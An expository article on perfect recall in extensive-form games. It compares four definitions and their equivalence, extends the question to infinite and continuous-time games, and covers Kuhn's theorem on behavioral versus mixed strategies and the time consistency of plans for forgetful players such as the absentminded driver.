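Kuhn defined perfect recall in 1953 without mentioning records. Selten gave a different definition in 1975, Osborne and Rubinstein gave one in 1994 that compares records, and Perea proposed a fourth in 2001. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger were surprised that hardly anyone had tried to show that these definitions are equivalent, and proved that they are, even in games that never end or that offer infinitely many actions.

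### Four definitions

All four definitions require the histories in an information set to be alike in some respect. Kuhn's definition requires that the same pure strategies of the player allow each of them. A pure strategy allows a history if, at each of the player's earlier moves, it picks the action that the player takes in that history. Whether play then reaches the history depends on chance and the other players.

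Let I and J be information sets of player i.

- **Kuhn:** if a pure strategy s of player i allows one history in I, it allows all of them. If Poss(s) is the set of histories that s allows, then I ∩ Poss(s) ≠ ∅ implies I ⊆ Poss(s).
- **Selten:** if one history in I comes after action a at J, all of them do. If F(J, a) is the set of histories that come after a at J, then I ∩ F(J, a) ≠ ∅ implies I ⊆ F(J, a).
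- **Osborne and Rubinstein:** all histories in I have the same record, so Xᵢ(h) = Xᵢ(h′) for any h and h′ in I.
- **Perea:** all histories in I contain the same earlier choices by the player, so Cᵢ(h) = Cᵢ(h′), where Cᵢ(h) is the set of these choices in no particular order. A choice is again an action at a particular information set.

In the forgotten-move tree, the information set d₂ contains the histories (L) and (R).

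| Definition | What it compares | At (L) | At (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Pure strategies that allow the history | Those that start with L | Those that start with R |
| Selten | Choice that the history comes after | L at d₁ | R at d₁ |
| Osborne and Rubinstein | Record | (d₁, L) | (d₁, R) |
| Perea | Set of earlier choices | {L at d₁} | {R at d₁} |

The tree fails all four definitions because the player took different actions at d₁ on the way to the two histories.

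Kuhn's definition also excludes games in which a player forgets something they knew, although it refers only to what a player can do. In the match-nature tree, where the player forgets the chance move, the strategy "continue after left, stop after right" allows (left, continue) but not (right, continue), though both histories are in the same information set.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger see a drawback in Kuhn's version because it refers to strategies, which one has to derive from the tree. Player 1 in the card game has sixteen pure strategies but only eight choices, so Selten's version takes less checking. Osborne and Rubinstein's version is still used, for example in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025).

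### Why they are equivalent

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the conditions are equivalent by showing that each implies the next and the last implies the first. In terms of histories, the proof is roughly as follows.

- Start with Kuhn's condition. A strategy that allows one history in I allows all of them, so exactly the same strategies allow each history in I.
- Selten's condition follows. Suppose that h and h′ are in I, and that h comes after a at J but h′ does not. Take a strategy that allows h′. If h′ passes through J, this strategy takes another action there and does not allow h. If h′ never passes through J, change the strategy so that it takes some action other than a at J. It still allows h′ but cannot allow h. In both cases a strategy allows one history in I and not the other, which contradicts the first step.
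- Next comes Osborne and Rubinstein's condition. If a history in I passes through J, the player takes some action a there. By Selten's condition, every other history in I also comes after a at J. So any entry in one history's record is in the records of all the others.
- Kuhn's condition follows from this. A strategy that allows h takes every action in the record at h. The record at h′ has the same entries, so the strategy allows h′ as well.

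The second step assumes that J offers an action other than a. Suppose the player in the match-nature tree sees the chance move but cannot stop. Every strategy then allows both (left, continue) and (right, continue), so the tree satisfies Kuhn's condition as stated above. It still fails the other three definitions, because the player has been at x₁ in one history and at x₂ in the other. This case does not arise in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework, where a choice must exclude at least one outcome that was still possible. In other frameworks, the four definitions are sure to agree only if every information set offers at least two actions.

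The third step shows that the records have the same entries, but not that the entries are in the same order. Perea's definition ignores order. Suppose the examination in which a coin decides whether the candidate gets question A or question B first also has a third question, which always comes last. When the candidate reaches it, she remembers both answers but not which question came first. If both answers were yes, one record is (A, yes, B, yes) and the other is (B, yes, A, yes). The records differ but the sets of earlier choices are the same, so at this information set Perea's condition holds and Osborne and Rubinstein's fails.

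The examination as a whole fails both definitions, because Perea's condition already fails at question A, where the candidate has answered B in some histories and not in others. In any tree, if one history passes through J and then K, and another through K and then J, some histories in K come after J and others don't. So whenever the order of past choices differs at one information set, the choices themselves differ at an earlier one, and the definitions give the same result for the whole game even if they give different results for a single information set.

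### Games that never end

Kuhn stated the definition only for finite games. Many economic models are infinite, because they have no last period or because players can choose any number in a range. In ultimatum bargaining, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use as an example, player 1 proposes how to split a sum by naming a number between 0 and 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects. Player 2 has a separate information set for each of the infinitely many proposals.

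Each player moves only once, so both have perfect recall. Now suppose player 1 can make a second proposal after a rejection, but remembers the first only to the nearest hundredth. Each of player 1's later information sets then contains infinitely many histories, all with different records, so the game fails all four definitions.

The proof of equivalence carries over to such games because it compares two histories at a time, each with only finitely many moves. The total number of histories, actions or information sets doesn't matter. However, the assumption that each node can be reached by pure strategies needs more support in large games. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger take this from an earlier theorem of their own.

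Perfect recall is more demanding in a game that never ends. A player with perfect recall never returns to an information set, so one who moves infinitely often must pass through infinitely many of them. A player with a fixed, finite number of memory states cannot do this.

In *Specifying a Game-Theoretic Extensive Form as an Abstract 5-ary Relation*, Streufert (2023) writes perfect recall as a single formula for both finite and infinite games. If a player takes an action at information set J and later moves at information set I, then every history in I must come after that action at J. He illustrates a failure with a story based on Selten's horse. A kid decides whether to do homework. If the kid does it, a dog decides whether to eat it. A teacher who receives no homework then excuses or fails the kid, without knowing whether the kid skipped it or the dog ate it. If the kid and the teacher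 are the same player, perfect recall fails, because at the second move this player has forgotten whether they did the homework.

### Nested choices

By Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's own characterization, a player has perfect recall exactly when any two of the player's choices, seen as sets of plays, are either disjoint or nested. This condition uses neither records nor strategies. The nodes of a game tree, also seen as sets of plays, always satisfy it.

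One direction of the proof is short. If two choices share a play, the player makes one first, say a at J, and the other later, say b at I. With perfect recall, every history in I comes after a at J. Therefore every play that includes b at I also includes a at J, so the later choice is contained in the earlier one.

For the other direction, suppose perfect recall fails, so that h and h′ are in the same information set I, but h comes after a at J and h′ does not. Let b be any action at I.

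- Some play goes through h and then takes b, so the two choices overlap.
- The player could take a different action at h, so some play includes a at J but not b at I.
- After taking b at h′, the player may never reach J, or may reach it and take a different action there. So some play includes b at I but not a at J.

The two choices overlap and neither contains the other.

The forgotten-move tree has four plays, Ll, Lr, Rl and Rr. The choice L consists of Ll and Lr, and the choice l consists of Ll and Rl. The two choices share Ll, but neither contains the other.

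Perfect recall also implies that, for any two of a player's information sets, the sets of plays passing through them are disjoint or nested, but this property does not guarantee perfect recall. In the forgotten-move tree, all four plays pass through both d₁ and d₂, so the two sets of plays are identical and therefore nested, even though the player forgets the choice made at d₁. The failure appears only when we compare the sets of plays that follow each choice.

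### Three requirements or two?

As before, information set I comes after information set J if some history in I extends some history in J. In these terms, Ritzberger's three requirements for perfect recall are as follows.

- **Order:** no information set comes after itself, and if I comes after J and J comes after K, then I comes after K.
- **Knowledge:** if I comes after J, and J never comes after I, then every history in I passes through J.
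- **Actions:** if two histories in I have passed through J, the player took the same action there in both.

| Tree | Order | Knowledge | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten-move | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Match-nature | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Piccione and Rubinstein's tree in which d₁ or d₂ can come first | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Absentminded driver | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Examination with questions A and B | Fails | Holds | Fails |

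Each requirement can therefore fail while the other two hold, and the order requirement can fail alone with or without absentmindedness. Two requirements fail in the examination, because a candidate reading question A may have answered yes or no to B.

Whether the three requirements are independent depends on their wording. The driver satisfies the knowledge requirement above, despite having forgotten at the second exit being at the first, because that requirement applies only when one information set clearly comes before the other. Without that restriction, every visit to an exit would have to follow an earlier visit to an exit, which is impossible because there has to be a first one. The stronger requirement thus excludes the driver without the order requirement. The same reasoning excludes every other failure of order, so the requirements on knowledge and actions would then be enough.

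Bonanno (2004), in *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games*, characterizes perfect recall through memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions.

Ritzberger (1997), in *Perfect Recall*, argued that rationality does not imply perfect recall, because it does not imply that a player's information sets have an order. If they do have one, Ritzberger thought, one can argue that perfect recall follows from rationality. In the later paper with Alós-Ferrer, Ritzberger took the firmer position that a game without perfect recall does not properly represent rational behaviour. The earlier distinction between order and perfect recall is hard to apply to a single person. A player who comes to d₁ from d₂ and remembers d₂ knows that this is the second move, so in that tree the order is missing only because the player forgets.

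### Memory between moves

The classical definitions apply only at a player's own moves. *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* also assigns each player information at nodes where someone else moves. It extends the requirement about knowledge to those nodes, so a player must always remember what they knew at earlier nodes.

This is possible only if players remember past knowledge at their own moves and the game is a "von Neumann game", meaning that all histories in an information set have the same length. Selten's horse is not such a game, because player 3's information set contains both (down) and (across, down). Suppose player 3 can count the actions. If player 1 goes across, one action has taken place and it is not player 3's turn, so player 3 can work out what player 1 did. If player 2 then goes down, player 3 has to forget this, because the information set does not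 separate the two histories. Player 3 has perfect recall by all four classical definitions, yet by the theorem, no other assumption about what player 3 knows between moves avoids the problem.

### Games without a tree

Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, model games without a tree or a fixed order of moves. They divide each player into agents, one for each decision, and specify what each agent can observe of chance and the other agents' actions. This information may determine an order. For example, if Alice knows what Bob does and Bob knows nothing about Alice's action, Bob must act first.

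In this model, a player has perfect recall if there is an order of the player's agents in which each knows everything the earlier ones knew and did. Heymann and colleagues consider this very close in spirit to the definition by records. The order may depend on chance, so an examination candidate with a normal memory qualifies even though a coin decides which question comes first. If Alice and Bob belong to one player and neither observes the other, the player does not qualify, just as in the forgotten-move tree. Actions can come from a continuous range, but each player may have only finitely many agents. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, by contrast, allow infinitely many moves.

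The classical definitions start from a tree, which already has an order. Heymann and colleagues do not start from a tree, so they have to prove that perfect recall implies an order, and they give an example of a game that has none. Alice, Bob and Carol sit round a table with their eyes closed. Each extends either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right, and if two people's hands touch, the third hears a clap. Each person's strategy says what to do with and without a clap. Any three strategies are consistent with exactly one outcome, so the game is formally well defined. But it can never start, because each person needs to know whether the other two have clapped before moving. A single player with these three people as agents could not have perfect recall.

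### Continuous time

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's theorem covers only discrete trees, in which every move has finitely many predecessors. This excludes games in continuous time, such as one in which a trader can buy or sell at any instant. There are infinitely many instants between any two, so one cannot build a record one entry at a time.

The condition on nested choices does not need such a list, and Rapsch uses it in a theory designed partly for problems in continuous time. In that theory, a single draw at the start selects a scenario that settles everything chance will do, and the players gradually learn about the scenario. The theory can therefore model Brownian motion, a continuous random path that often represents prices, which does not fit the usual model of chance as a player who makes moves.

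Perfect recall then has two parts. "Endogenous" recall requires that, within each scenario, if two of a player's choices share a play, one contains the other. "Exogenous" recall requires that the player never loses information about the scenario from one move to a later one. The forgotten-move tree fails endogenous recall. The match-nature tree fails only exogenous recall, because the player remembers continuing but not what chance did.

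A harder problem is that strategies in continuous time may not determine what happens, even if the player forgets nothing. Suppose a switch is off at noon, and the player's strategy is to have it on at each later instant if it was on at some earlier instant, and off otherwise. If the player acts once a minute, the switch stays off forever. In continuous time it could also stay off forever, but it could instead be off up to and including one o'clock and on at every instant afterwards, because before any instant after one there is another instant after one when the switch was already on. The switch could come on in the same way after any other time from noon onwards, so the strategy is consistent with infinitely many outcomes. Kuhn's definition depends on which histories a strategy allows, so it is difficult to apply here.

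*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) shows that, in a broad class of games whose plays are paths of actions through time, strategies always lead to exactly one outcome if and only if the relevant part of time is well-ordered. This means that every nonempty set of instants has a first one. Whole minutes counted from a starting point are well-ordered, but continuous time is not, because there is no first instant after one o'clock. The theory therefore excludes the typical continuous-time game and instead approximates it by games on well-ordered grids of times.

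A well-ordered grid need not be discrete. A player could move at 11:00, 11:30, 11:45 and so on, halving the time left before noon at each step, and then move at noon. The move at noon has infinitely many predecessors, so Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's theorem does not settle whether the four definitions agree in such a game.

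## What does perfect recall guarantee about random strategies?

The classical definitions of perfect recall use information sets, not probability, but its best-known consequence is about players who randomize. Kuhn proved that behavioral strategies, in which a player draws each action at random when it is needed, can achieve everything mixed strategies can if the player has perfect recall, but not otherwise.

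### Kuhn's theorem

Two strategies of player i are outcome-equivalent if they lead to each terminal history with the same probability, whatever strategies the other players use. For a finite game in which every information set offers at least two actions, Kuhn's theorem has two parts:

- If player i has perfect recall, every mixed strategy of player i has an outcome-equivalent behavioral strategy.
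- If every mixed strategy of player i has an outcome-equivalent behavioral strategy, player i has perfect recall.

Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks, including Osborne and Rubinstein's, prove only the first part. They find that the second part can fail in games with unawareness if a player becomes aware of new actions during play.

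The probability of a terminal history z is a product with one factor for each player and one for chance. If player i uses a mixed strategy, player i's factor is the total probability of the pure strategies that allow z. If player i uses a behavioral strategy, it is the product of the probabilities of the actions that player i takes along z. The other factors do not depend on player i's strategy. Two of player i's strategies are therefore equivalent if they give the same factor at every terminal history, and there is no need to check them against every strategy of the other players.

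### Building the behavioral strategy

Take a mixed strategy, and let w(h) be the total probability it puts on pure strategies that allow the history h. If h lies in player i's information set I, the behavioral strategy takes action a at I with probability

β(a at I) = w(h, a) / w(h).

This is the share of the strategies still in play at I that choose a there. If w(h) is 0, the mixed strategy never leads to I, and any probabilities will do.

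The formula uses a particular history h, but a behavioral strategy can have only one set of probabilities for the whole of I. Under perfect recall, all histories in I have the same record, so the same pure strategies allow each of them, and the fraction is the same whichever h we use.

It remains to check that player i's factor comes out right. Suppose that player i moves k times along z, and let w₁, …, wₖ be the values of w after each of these moves. Before the first move w is 1, because every pure strategy allows it. Moves by others do not affect w. The product of the behavioral probabilities is therefore

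(w₁ / 1) × (w₂ / w₁) × … × (wₖ / wₖ₋₁) = wₖ.

This is the total probability of the pure strategies that allow z, as required. If a denominator is 0, an earlier factor is 0, so both strategies give z probability 0.

In the card game, suppose player 1 draws one of three plans.

| Plan | Probability | With a high card | With a low card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | Bet, then double | Bet, then double |
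| B | 1/4 | Bet, then stay single | Bet, then stay single |
| C | 1/4 | Bet, then double | Fold (but double at the second move) |

Player 1 bets with a high card under all three plans and then doubles under A and C, so the behavioral strategy assigns probability 1 to betting at H₁ and 3/4 to doubling at H₂. At L₁ it assigns probability 3/4 to betting. Only A and B allow play to reach L₂, and of these two only A calls for doubling there, so the probability of doubling at L₂ is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Plan C's instruction to double with a low card is excluded because play never reaches L₂ under C. Under the behavioral strategy, player 1 therefore bets and doubles with a low card with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which is the probability of plan A.

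The behavioral strategy does lose a correlation. Under the mixed strategy, a player 1 who would stay single with a high card would also stay single with a low one, because only plan B stays single. Under the behavioral strategy, the two choices are independent. This never affects an outcome, because chance deals only one card and so no play passes through both H₂ and L₂. Correlation between a player's earlier and later moves in the same play does matter, but the behavioral strategy can preserve it because, with perfect recall, the player knows the earlier action at the later information set.

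### What goes wrong when the player forgets

If player 1 forgets the card after betting, H₂ and L₂ merge into M. The three plans are still available, since each gives the same instruction for the second move with either card. At M, the formula gives a probability of doubling of 3/4 after a high card and 2/3 after a low one. A behavioral strategy has only one probability of doubling at M, so none is equivalent to this mixed strategy.

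The loss need not cost the player anything. The forgetful player 1's best guarantee, 60 cents a game, requires only a behavioral strategy.

The forgotten-move tree gives a simpler failure. Suppose the player tosses a coin before the first choice and plays L and l on heads, R and r on tails. To get the same result with a behavioral strategy, the player would have to choose L with some probability x and l with some probability y such that

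- xy = 1/2, so that L and l occur together half the time;
- x(1 − y) = 0, so that r never follows L;
- (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1/2, so that R and r occur together half the time.

The second equation requires x = 0 or y = 1, but the first rules out x = 0 and the third rules out y = 1.

A similar construction proves the second part of Kuhn's theorem for any game without revisits. If perfect recall fails, some information set I contains two histories h and h′ such that h comes after an action a at J and h′ does not. Let s be a pure strategy that allows h and takes some action b at I. Let s′ be a pure strategy that allows h′, takes an action other than a at J, and takes an action c different from b at I. If a coin toss chooses between s and s′, play can reach h only under s, which takes b there, so c never follows h. An equivalent behavioral strategy would have to reach h with positive probability,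 so it could never take c at I. But c does follow h′ under s′, so the behavioral strategy would also have to take c at I with positive probability, which is a contradiction.

### Drawing the actions in advance

The opposite conversion, from a behavioral strategy to a mixed one, needs much less than perfect recall. Before the game, the player independently draws an action for each information set, using the probabilities in the behavioral strategy, and then plays that action on reaching the set. The drawn actions together make up a pure strategy, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. If no play meets an information set twice, the player uses each drawn action at most once, so it makes no difference whether the player draws it before the game or on reaching the information set.

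So the player who forgets the card and the player in the forgotten-move tree can both still replace any behavioral strategy with a mixed one. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that this conversion also works in infinite games, since their framework excludes revisits. For finite games, they cite Ritzberger's earlier result that the conversion is always possible only if there are no revisits.

The absentminded driver would open the same envelope at both exits and so do the same thing twice. A behavioral strategy requires a fresh draw at each exit, and Piccione and Rubinstein make this explicit by describing it as a random device that works independently on every visit. A fair coin gives different results in the two cases:

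| Strategy | Disastrous area | Home | Motel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once before setting out: always leave or always continue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Toss at each exit: leave or continue | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With absentmindedness, both conversions fail. The driver who tosses a coin at each exit leaves at the second one with probability 1/4. No mixed strategy does this, because neither pure strategy ever leaves at the second exit. The driver who tosses once and follows the result at both exits leaves at the first exit half the time and otherwise never leaves. No behavioral strategy does this, because a driver who randomizes independently at each exit will sometimes continue at the first and leave at the second.

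These results imply that randomizing can help someone who is playing alone only if the tree has absentmindedness. A mixed strategy never helps, because its expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, which can't exceed the best of them. Without absentmindedness, a behavioral strategy can't help either, since some mixed strategy is equivalent to it. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with this result and its converse, that in any tree with absentmindedness there are payoffs for which some behavioral strategy beats every pure one. For example, the payoff could be 1 at an ending that no pure strategy reaches and 0 at all the others. A behavioral strategy that takes every action with positive probability then has a positive expected payoff, while every pure strategy gets 0.

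### A forgetful player with an opponent

Randomizing can help against an opponent even without absentmindedness, because it makes a player harder to predict. Suppose a forgetful player 1 chooses L or R and then l or r, as in the forgotten-move tree. Player 2 sees neither choice and names one of the two matched pairs, (L, l) or (R, r). Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 by playing the matched pair that player 2 did not name. Otherwise no money changes hands.

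| Player 1 plays | Player 2 names (L, l) | Player 2 names (R, r) |
|---|---|---|
| (L, l) | 0 | 1 |
| (L, r) | 0 | 0 |
| (R, l) | 0 | 0 |
| (R, r) | 1 | 0 |

With a mixed strategy, player 1 can toss a coin between (L, l) and (R, r) and win half the time, whatever player 2 names. With a behavioral strategy that chooses L with probability x and l with probability y, player 1 wins with probability xy if player 2 names (R, r) and (1 − x)(1 − y) if player 2 names (L, l). The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so they cannot both exceed 1/4. The most player 1 can guarantee is therefore 1/4, by tossing a separate coin for each choice. Half the time the coins produce a mismatched pair, which wins nothing.

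A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has one in mixed strategies. In this game, each player tosses a fair coin to choose between the matched pairs, and player 1 wins half the time. With perfect recall, we can use Kuhn's theorem to convert such an equilibrium into one in behavioral strategies.

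Without it, this game has no equilibrium in behavioral strategies. Player 2 can hold player 1's chance of winning to 1/4 or less against any behavioral strategy, and in an equilibrium would do so. But player 2 names one of the two pairs at most half the time, so player 1 can win with probability at least 1/2 by always playing that pair.

Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, also published a counterexample showing that a finite game without perfect recall may have no equilibrium in behavioral strategies. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, mention that Başar and Olsder had noted the problem informally some years earlier.

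Lambert and colleagues give an example of their own with an absentminded driver, in which a policeman is chasing the driver. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit catches anyone who leaves there. The driver gains 1 by escaping and the policeman loses 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver escapes with probability

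p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and the driver's best reply is always a pure strategy. But if the driver uses a pure strategy, the policeman knows where to wait, and the driver would rather switch to the other pure strategy. Lambert and colleagues conclude that there is no equilibrium in behavioral strategies. A behavioral strategy can guarantee an escape probability of at most about 0.38, at p ≈ 0.62. The driver can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin before setting out and then, depending on the result, always leaving or always continuing.

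In both games the mixed strategy helps by coordinating moves that the player cannot connect by memory. If player 1 in the naming game is a team, with Alice choosing first and Bob second, both need to see the same coin toss before they separate. A single forgetful player needs to remember the toss at the second choice. But a player who remembers that the coin came up heads, and that heads meant (L, l), can work out that the first choice was L, which the information set represents as forgotten. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* distinguishes two types of extra information that strategies can contain when perfect recall fails. The first is found in both behavioral and mixed strategies, the second only in mixed strategies. Adding either type to the player's information sets divides them more finely and restores perfect recall.

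A forgetful player 1 should therefore expect either 1/2 or 1/4 in the naming game, depending on whether the player can carry the result of a coin toss from one move to the next, which the tree does not specify.

### Choosing at random among behavioral strategies

Isbell allowed players to randomize both before and during the game. A player first draws a behavioral strategy at random, then follows it, drawing actions as the game proceeds. This class of strategies includes mixed strategies, which randomize only before the game, and behavioral strategies, which randomize only during it. Isbell called any strategy in this class a mixed strategy, Selten called it a behavior strategy mixture, and Hillas and Kvasov call it a general strategy.

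Mixtures of behavioral strategies add nothing to mixed strategies unless a player is absentminded, because otherwise each behavioral strategy in the mixture has an equivalent mixed strategy. With absentmindedness, such mixtures can be necessary. Halpern and Pass report that in 1957 Isbell found a game with no equilibrium in either behavioral or mixed strategies.

A small variation on the driver's trip has this property. The driver no longer cares about the destination, but a detective, who sees nothing of the trip, guesses where it will end. The driver pays the detective one dollar for correctly guessing the disastrous area or the motel, and two dollars for correctly guessing home. The driver wants to keep the average payment low whatever the detective guesses.

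| What the driver may use | Best strategy | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Average payment against the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed strategies | Always leave or always continue, with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| Behavioral strategies | Leave with probability 1/3 at each exit | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 44 cents |
| Mixtures of behavioral strategies | With probability 4/5, toss a fair coin at each exit; with probability 1/5, always continue | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 40 cents |

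With the mixture, the driver pays an average of 40 cents whatever the detective guesses. If the detective guesses the disastrous area two times in five, the motel two times in five and home one time in five, every ending costs the driver 40 cents on average, so no strategy does better.

The game therefore has no equilibrium in which the driver uses a behavioral or a mixed strategy. Against a detective who replies optimally, the driver pays more than 44 cents with a behavioral strategy and at least 50 with a mixed one. But the mixture of tossing a coin at each exit and always continuing averages 40 cents against any detective, so at least one of those two strategies costs 40 cents or less against this one, and the driver would gain by switching to it. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies only when players are limited to pure strategies and random choices among them,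 and this driver has other options.

Halpern and Pass draw on a 1988 proof by Alpern which implies that, in any finite game, a player never has to mix more than some fixed number of behavioral strategies. Without such a limit, a mixture could be very complicated, because there are infinitely many behavioral strategies. Halpern and Pass think it may therefore seem unreasonable to expect players with limited resources to use one. The limit exists because only a strategy's factor at each terminal history matters, so one can represent the strategy as a point with one coordinate per terminal history. If there are n terminal histories, any average of such points is also an average of at most n + 1 of them.

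### Infinitely many actions

Kuhn's proof adds up the probabilities of pure strategies, which is straightforward when there are finitely many. When players can choose from a continuous range, it may not even be clear what probability a mixed strategy gives to an outcome.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger illustrate the problem with ultimatum bargaining. Player 1 proposes a number between 0 and 1, and a pure strategy for player 2 can be any set of proposals to accept. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that they are not measurable, which means the usual theory of probability assigns them no length. Suppose player 2 accepts exactly the proposals in such a set, and player 1 draws a proposal uniformly at random. The probability of acceptance would be the length of the set, so that probability does not exist. Both players have perfect recall, and each strategy makes sense on its own, but the two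 strategies together do not produce a probability distribution over outcomes.

A second difficulty is how to define the mixed strategy itself. Player 2's pure strategies are functions from proposals to answers, and Robert Aumann showed in 1961 that probability distributions on large enough sets of functions do not always give distributions over outcomes. In 1964 he proposed starting instead from a random device that produces a reading, such as a number between 0 and 1. A mixed strategy is then a rule that assigns a pure strategy to each reading. The probability of a set of pure strategies is the probability of the readings that lead to it, if the rule is regular enough for that probability to exist.

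With this definition, Aumann extended the first part of Kuhn's theorem to games with perfect recall that never end and in which each set of actions resembles the interval from 0 to 1. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, his version establishes equivalence only for a given strategy of the opponents, not for all their strategies at once, but they consider this restriction acceptable in practice. Ten years later, Schwarz (1974) extended the second part in *Ways of randomizing and the problem of their equivalence*, proving under mild measurability assumptions that perfect recall is also necessary beyond the countable case.

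Heymann and colleagues prove both parts for continuous sets of actions in their games without a tree. They avoid the bargaining problem by defining strategies as measurable, which excludes player 2's irregular rule. Such a rule is unlikely to be needed in applications, but excluding it means that a player's information no longer determines which strategies are available, since player 2 sees the exact proposal but cannot use every possible rule for responding to it.

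Games that never end also raise a practical difficulty. Kuhn's theorem relies on strategies that can use unlimited memory of the past, as Main and Randour note in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*. Suppose a player chooses a or b in every round of an endless game. Before the first round, the player draws p uniformly between 0 and 1, then chooses a with probability p in each round and has to remember only p. With perfect recall, an equivalent behavioral strategy needs no initial draw. After choosing a in k of the first n rounds, the player chooses it next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). But this requires keeping track of k and n, which grow without limit.

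## What happens to a good plan when the player will forget?

A player with perfect recall who has found the best plan for a game provably has no reason to drop it halfway through, as long as their preferences stay the same and nothing unexpected happens. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that a player who forgets can have such a reason. Most of the argument that followed was about one of their examples, the absentminded driver.

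The theorem is that, with perfect recall, a strategy is ex ante optimal exactly when it is time consistent. A strategy is ex ante optimal if no other has a higher expected payoff, calculated before the first move. It is time consistent if, at every information set the player can reach while following it, no other strategy for the rest of the game has a higher expected payoff, given what the player should believe there.

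The test for time consistency is demanding because, at each information set, it compares the plan with every revision of the current and later actions. It also assumes that the player would stick to the revision. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that a player who knows they might revise again later would be naive to assume this.

### Why perfect recall protects a plan

Suppose a player with perfect recall reaches an information set I and finds a better plan for the rest of the game. If one history in a later information set of that player passes through I, they all do, so the revision changes nothing in plays that miss I. If the revision gains 1 at I, and the original plan reaches I with probability 1/4, then including the revision from the start would have raised the expected payoff by 1/4. An optimal plan therefore cannot be improved in this way.

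A time-consistent plan is also optimal. It is best at each information set where the player might make their first move. The player cannot influence which of these sets is reached, so a plan that is best at each of them is best overall.

The first argument fails in the match-nature tree, where the player sees chance go left or right, can stop for a payoff of 2, and forgets the chance move on continuing. These are the plans that use no randomness:

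| Plan | Payoff after left | Payoff after right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after left; continue after right and choose R | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Continue after left and choose L; stop after right | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always continue and choose L | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Always continue and choose R | −6 | 4 | −1 |

The best plan averages 3. But a player who sees chance go left would now rather continue and choose L, for 3 instead of 2. Including this change in the original plan would have been a mistake, because the final choice must be the same after left and right, and changing it to L gains 1 after left but loses 6 after right.

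No strategy for this tree is time consistent, because the player wants the final choice to be L for certain after left and R for certain after right.

### Can a player revise a choice they will not remember revising?

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, found it hard to make sense of the player's wish to revise. The player would have to change their behaviour at the final choice, where they cannot observe that they have departed from the plan and will presumably believe they have followed it. Under the best plan, the player reaches the final choice only if chance went right, so they will conclude that it did and choose R. Continuing after left then leads to −6, so the player should stop as planned.

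Battigalli thinks the objection is even stronger if the player is a team in which one member sees the chance move and another makes the final choice. The first member cannot signal that chance went left, and the second would take the decision to continue as a sign that it went right.

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for teams that cannot communicate well, but point out that someone may be able to pass on an order but not the information behind it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery, yet able to signal whether to fire. Likewise, a person may be unable to memorise a long report but able to remember what they decided after reading it.

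If orders can get through, however, the player could choose L after left and R after right, for an average of 3.5. The tree rules this out by putting both histories in one information set. Battigalli says the model should explicitly include any way of changing one's later beliefs, which would make it a different decision problem. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a complete model should specify when the player can decide and how far earlier knowledge can influence the final choice. They disagree with Battigalli over whether the original tree already specifies this, and his reading better fits the usual meaning of an information set.

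Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker test called constrained time consistency. A player who reconsiders at an information set may change the action there and at information sets that the original plan never reaches. They expect to follow the plan everywhere else. Every optimal strategy passes this test, and with perfect recall the test is equivalent to ordinary time consistency.

But some inferior plans also pass the test. In the match-nature tree, a player can plan to continue after left, stop after right, and choose L at the final choice. A player who continued after right would expect to choose L and get −2, so they stop. The plan therefore passes, although it averages only 2.5. The test does reject the plan of always stopping, because that plan never reaches the final choice, and a player who sees chance go left is therefore free to continue and plan on L.

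### Bad plans that look good halfway

A plan can also pass the full test for time consistency without being optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with their tree in which chance decides whether the player comes to d₁ or d₂ first. At each information set the player can stop or continue, but cannot tell whether this is their first or second move. Suppose the payoff is 3 for stopping at the first move, 0 for stopping at the second, and 2 for continuing twice.

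The best plan is to stop at both information sets, which always gives a payoff of 3. Always continuing gives only 2. When a player who always continues reaches d₁, they have already continued once with probability 1/2, so stopping now gives 3 if this is the first move and 0 if it is the second, an average of 1.5. Continuing here and stopping at d₂ would average 1. Sticking to the plan gives 2, so always continuing is time consistent even though it is worse than the best plan.

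The forgotten-move tree has a different problem. Its best plan is R followed by r, which yields a payoff of 2, while L followed by l yields 1 and mismatched choices yield 0. A player who plans L and l gains nothing by changing either choice alone, since that produces a mismatch. The plan also passes Battigalli's test, but it fails the test for time consistency because at the first choice the player could switch to R and r together.

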